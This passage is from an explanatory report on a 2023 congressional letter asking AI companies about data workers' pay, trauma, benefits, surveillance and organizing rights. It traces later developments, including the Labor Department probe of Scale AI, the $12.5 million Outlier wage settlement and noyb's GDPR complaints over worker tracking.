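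The members also left companies to decide what counted as traumatizing, whereas Partnership on AI's template asks developers for their definition. Question 5a covers help for workers who have already seen disturbing material, but not ways to limit how much they see, such as time limits or the right to refuse a task. Such limits seem to be rare. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 1% of workers said their employer capped the time they spent on sensitive content, and 62% said it offered no mental-health support.

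In question 5b, the members asked whether companies guarantee benefits or compensation for injuries from platform work, such as repetitive stress injury and back pain, and added, "If not, why not?" Many companies would have had to answer no, because workers' compensation, the insurance for employees injured on the job, generally doesn't cover independent contractors in the United States. A company that gave this reason would have raised the question of whether it was misclassifying its workers, that is, treating them as contractors when the law would count them as employees.

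The members asked in question 5c whether data workers have access to employer-provided healthcare, sick days and paid parental leave. A plain "yes" could be true of a company's direct employees but not of everyone else who worked on its data. A full answer would have stated which benefits each category of worker in 2a received.

### Accuracy, privacy and organizing

Question 6 is unusual because the members asked companies to explain how bad working conditions can make models less accurate and more biased. The question assumes that bad conditions can have these effects, but the letter contains little evidence for this. The sub-questions cover the steps companies take against these risks, the time they allow per task, the training they provide, and how they detect bias.

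Companies could have answered all of these questions with descriptions alone, although developers measure the quality of their labels. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions, the labelers whose work trained the models agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Labelers who share a bias can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. A better test would compare error rates when workers have more or less time. The members didn't ask for such data, so even complete answers from all nine companies might not have settled whether better working conditions improve AI.

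Question 7 covers the privacy of both workers and consumers. The members asked what data companies collect about their workers, whether they log keystrokes or take pictures or video, and whether they have a privacy policy for such data. The members also asked how companies protect consumers' information when they pass it to data workers. Here too, a company's answer had to cover its vendors and platforms.

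In Question 8, the members asked what standards, policies or procedures ensure freedom of association and collective bargaining. Because it has no sub-questions, it is the easiest of the eight to answer with a general statement of support for workers' rights. The members did not ask whether any data workers had a union, or whether a company or vendor had dismissed people who tried to organize, although they had cited such a case among the raters for Google's AI.

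### What outsiders could have compared

If the companies had released full answers, researchers could have used the vendor and platform names to connect developers to independent evidence such as Fairwork's ratings. They could also have used the list of countries to compare required hourly rates with local minimum wages. Workers could have checked written policies against their own experience. Companies with similar products could have come under pressure to explain differences in their policies, for example, why one might forfeit suspended workers' balances while another paid them out.

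The members also asked "why not?" 13 times across the eight questions, so a company without a pay policy or an appeals process had to give a reason or visibly leave the question unanswered.

Companies could reasonably have objected that four weeks was a short time to collect vendor records going back to 2020. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) later gave developers four weeks, with extensions of up to two more, to complete a larger questionnaire of 100 indicators, though it focused on a single model. One indicator covers how the people who create new training data are compensated, where they are located and what labor protections they have.

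IBM met every indicator on how it acquired its data, including this one, while OpenAI met only 8% of them. Microsoft declined to take part. Wan and colleagues generally also award a point when a developer explains that a contract prevents disclosure, so IBM could have earned its score without publishing wages. Still, the score suggests that a large company can account for its data workers in some detail.

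## The replies, and what later became known about Scale AI

For its article *US civil society groups demand better conditions for AI workers*, Computer Weekly asked all nine companies about their answers to the letter. Scale AI confirmed that it had replied to the members of Congress and declined to comment further. Microsoft said it had nothing to share. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

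The other seven companies may also have replied to Congress, even though they did not respond to the magazine. Microsoft's answer is consistent with either having replied to Congress or not. Anywhere from one to nine companies could therefore have replied.

The reporter also asked Jayapal whether the answers were satisfactory, but had no answer by publication. No company or member of Congress appears to have published a reply since. The closest public indication of what Scale AI replied is its statement of 7 September 2023, in which the company described how it reviewed pay but gave no rates.

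### An appeal to Schumer

In October 2023, 24 worker and civil society groups wrote to Senator Schumer that the companies had "failed to adequately answer" the members' questions. The signatories included Turkopticon, the Alphabet Workers Union, the AI Now Institute and TechEquity Collaborative, which published the letter.

The groups did not quote a reply, name a company whose answers fell short, or identify a question that went unanswered. They may have been complaining about nine evasive replies, a mixture of thin and missing replies, or just the lack of anything public. They also wrote less than three weeks after the deadline, so some replies may just have been late. Some of the groups may have known more than they wrote. For instance, the members had cited Turkopticon's testimony, and congressional staff could have told it about the replies. But outsiders cannot check the groups' judgment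 without seeing the replies.

Most of the groups' letter is about other workers, such as Amazon warehouse staff whose scanners measure the seconds between items. The one paragraph on data workers largely repeats the members' claims, including that a third of working time is unpaid.

The groups made eight demands of Congress. The first was to "prioritize the health, safety, and wages" of data workers. Others included a stronger right to organize, protection from invasive surveillance and automated management, and an end to policies that encourage companies to turn jobs into gig work. The groups did not name a bill or ask Schumer to seek hearings or subpoenas, though Congress could have forced the companies to answer only by subpoena.

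### Pay and employment status

More came out about pay at Scale AI through a federal investigation and a series of lawsuits. Neither the reporters nor the lawyers who described these cases traced them to the members' letter.

By August 2024, the US Labor Department was investigating whether Scale complied with the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages, overtime and record-keeping. The act protects employees but not genuine independent contractors, so the case probably depended on whether Scale had misclassified its workers. The department closed the investigation in May 2025, according to a source quoted in Babu's Reuters story, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*. Scale said it was "pleased with the update."

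The closure does not show that Scale had paid people lawfully. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reported that the Trump administration was loosening enforcement on contract work at the time, and that the investigation also covered Upwork and the staffing firm HireArt. Either a change of policy or a lack of evidence could explain the decision.

By then Scale was also facing lawsuits in California. Steve McKinney had sued in San Francisco in December 2024. He was a former worker on Outlier, the platform where Scale hires people to write and rate material for language models. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or refuse payment when a project ran over its time limit.

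A time limit can make an advertised hourly rate misleading. Suppose a company offers $30 an hour and allows one hour for a task that takes ninety minutes. The worker earns $20 an hour if pay stops at the limit, and nothing if the company refuses to pay for late tasks. Yet the company could truthfully have reported $30 when the members asked what hourly rates it required.

McKinney's central claim was that Scale's workers were employees under California law. The state uses what lawyers call the ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of the following:

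- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition is an obvious problem for Scale, because these workers label the data it sells. On the first condition, McKinney alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice.

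The two sides reached a $12.5 million settlement through a mediator, and the court gave it preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. Scale denied liability, and no court decided whether McKinney was right. The settlement covers contributors who worked for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. There appears to be no public report of final approval, which a judge normally considers after class members have had a chance to object.

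King & Siegel argue that Scale's willingness to pay shows how hard it is for companies like it to pass the ABC test. The law firm has an interest in this reading, since its post also invites workers with similar claims to get in touch. The $12.5 million is also a small amount for Scale, about 0.04% of the more than $29 billion at which Meta's investment valued the company in June 2025. Scale might have paid that much just to avoid a trial.

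Each worker may also receive little. The average payment can't be calculated without knowing how many people are in the class, but before lawyers' fees it would be $1,250 for 10,000 people and $250 for 50,000.

Chloe Agape brought another suit on 9 May 2025, the day the Labor Department dropped its investigation. She had started as a contractor in November 2023, moved to an hourly job by March 2024 and to a salaried one that June, and claimed to have done similar work in all three. If true, this would weaken Scale's position, because a worker's legal status is supposed to depend on the working relationship rather than the label in the contract. Agape also alleged that Scale's time-tracking software left out meetings and phone calls, and that the company discouraged her from recording overtime.

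Natalia Montalvo, a Scale spokesperson, told Gazetteer SF that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive" and that Scale's teams worked hard to ensure fair pay. The company said it would defend itself against inaccurate claims.

The California settlement does nothing for the taskers in the Philippines whose complaints the members had cited, or for people on Outlier elsewhere. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India describes comparing pairs of AI answers for about five hours a day over about three days. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged breach of policy and paid none of the roughly $20 to $30 the worker had earned. Even full payment would have come to only about $1.30 to $2 an hour.

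When the members asked how much suspended workers forfeited each year, they were asking about losses like this one. This is one person's account, and Outlier may have had a reason for the suspension. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch about accusations of wage theft but would not answer specific questions.

### Disturbing content

In January 2025 another group of Scale contractors sued, alleging that Scale made them work through disturbing and sometimes traumatic material and offered them no psychological help, according to Gazetteer SF. King & Siegel describe the plaintiffs as Outlier workers who had to write prompts involving violence and abuse.

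The members' evidence on trauma had come from Kenyans who read and labeled disturbing text for OpenAI. The new suit concerned a different recipient of the letter and a different task, writing violent prompts, which requires workers to imagine the scene themselves. Whether writing does more harm than labeling is an open question, but a company that thinks of traumatic work only as content moderation could easily fail to offer these workers any help.

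The outcome of this suit is unclear. The $12.5 million settlement resolved wage and hour claims, so it is not evidence of whether the contractors got adequate support.

### Surveillance and identity checks

The members had relied on a 2018 report about Upwork for evidence of screenshots and keystroke logs. The Vienna privacy group noyb made much more detailed allegations about Scale itself when it filed five complaints with European regulators on 27 October 2026. In its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb put Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers. Remotasks had advertised 240,000 in 2023. Neither figure shows how many people were active at one time.

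The complaints are based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. One went to the regulator in France, one to Italy, one to the Netherlands and two to Austria, each on behalf of a single Outlier worker. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that a company with a main office in the EU usually deals with one lead regulator, but Scale has no such office. Four regulators will therefore consider similar claims, and they could disagree.

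noyb objects to trackers on workers' devices and to repeated identity checks by an outside company, Persona. It also says that four workers asked Scale for their personal data and got no answer. Scale has a separate tool that monitors workers' screens on some projects, and it is easy to confuse with the trackers.

| Method | What it collects | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Web trackers | IP addresses, identifiers and page details; allegedly also cursor movements and typing | Outside services, including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory |
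| Identity checks | Images of identity documents and the worker's face | Persona |
| Screen monitoring | An image of the screen about once a minute, and sometimes video | Scale AI |

A tracker is code in a web page that makes the visitor's browser send information to another company. Advertisers use trackers to follow people across sites, and website owners use them to see how visitors behave. The Dutch complaint draws on a record of one worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026, which shows connections to at least seven tracking services, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged keyboard input and cursor activity and contacted its servers every few seconds. Reuters reported that the filings mentioned up to 19 trackers, and that researchers thought the records were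 detailed enough to replay a work session.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that contributors must consent to them. It said it needs its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

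Scale is right about disclosure, at least in part. In Outlier's *Privacy Policy*, the company says it collects information automatically through cookies and pixel tags, which are common tracking methods. The March 2026 version also describes sharing personal information with social-media and advertising networks for marketing, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. So Outlier almost certainly uses trackers of some kind, and the dispute is mainly about how much they collect and whether Scale has a legal basis for collecting it.

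Consent may be a weak defense, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and someone who can only earn money by accepting a tracker may not be free to refuse. Preventing fraud is a better reason to check a worker's identity, since a client needs to know that the person who passed a chemistry test is the one writing the chemistry answers. But it is hard to see how preventing fraud would justify sending data to an advertising network. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Facebook's parent, Meta, is also connected to Outlier through the 49% of Scale it bought in June 2025.

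In a notice from August 2026, Scale claims a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, rather than consent, as the legal basis for its screen-monitoring tool. This basis requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers switch the tool on themselves and may refuse, but Popular AI notes that those who refuse cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. They can still work on other projects. The trackers may have a different legal basis, but the notice shows that Scale's general statement about consent is too simple.

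Consent would not excuse the unanswered data requests either. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, so that complaint may depend simply on whether Scale received the requests and answered them in time.

The notice also answers some of the members' 2023 questions about pictures, video and keystrokes. Scale says the tool cannot use the webcam or microphone, and cannot record keystrokes except as text visible on the screen. Scale normally deletes screen images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it may keep video for 90 days. The images can include private messages or other browser tabs. An automated detection can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases one image may be enough. This makes the members' question about human review more pressing than it was in 2023.

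As of late October 2026, no regulator had ruled on any of the five complaints.

### What developers disclose

The members had also asked the companies what they published about data workers. Independent researchers partly answered this on 18 October 2023, a week after the deadline, in the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scored ten AI developers, including six of the letter's recipients: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta and OpenAI. On the seven indicators for data labor, which included wages and workers' locations, the ten developers earned an average of 17% of the available points.

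The researchers scored only public information, so a developer could have sent the members a full private answer and still received zero. But the score shows that the members could not have found most of this information on their own.

IBM did far better than OpenAI on data in the 2025 edition of the index. That edition is a poor measure of progress since 2023, because the researchers had cut the number of indicators on data labor and changed how they collected information. The index rates companies that develop models, so it has never scored Scale AI as a supplier of data work.

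### Congress after the letter

The signatories' chances of forcing an answer got worse in January 2025. Sanders and Wyden lost their committee chairmanships when Republicans took control of the Senate, and Bowman and Porter left the House.

The federal government meanwhile became a larger customer of Scale. According to Rijo, Scale announced in May 2026 that the Department of War's AI office had raised the maximum it could spend under its agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million. Actual spending may be lower. Congress could write conditions on data workers' pay into the rules for such contracts, which would give it leverage over Scale that the 2023 letter did not provide.

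Markey has kept working on AI and labor. His 2026 AI Accountability Agenda lists bills on automated management and workplace surveillance, but it does not mention the people who train AI. The bills could still affect data workers, because Outlier monitors screens and may suspend people after an automated detection. That depends largely on how each bill defines a worker. If a bill protects only employees, Outlier's contributors would be left out unless they first proved that Scale had misclassified them. Covering independent contractors too would remove that requirement for people in the United States, but probably not for workers in countries like the Philippines and India.
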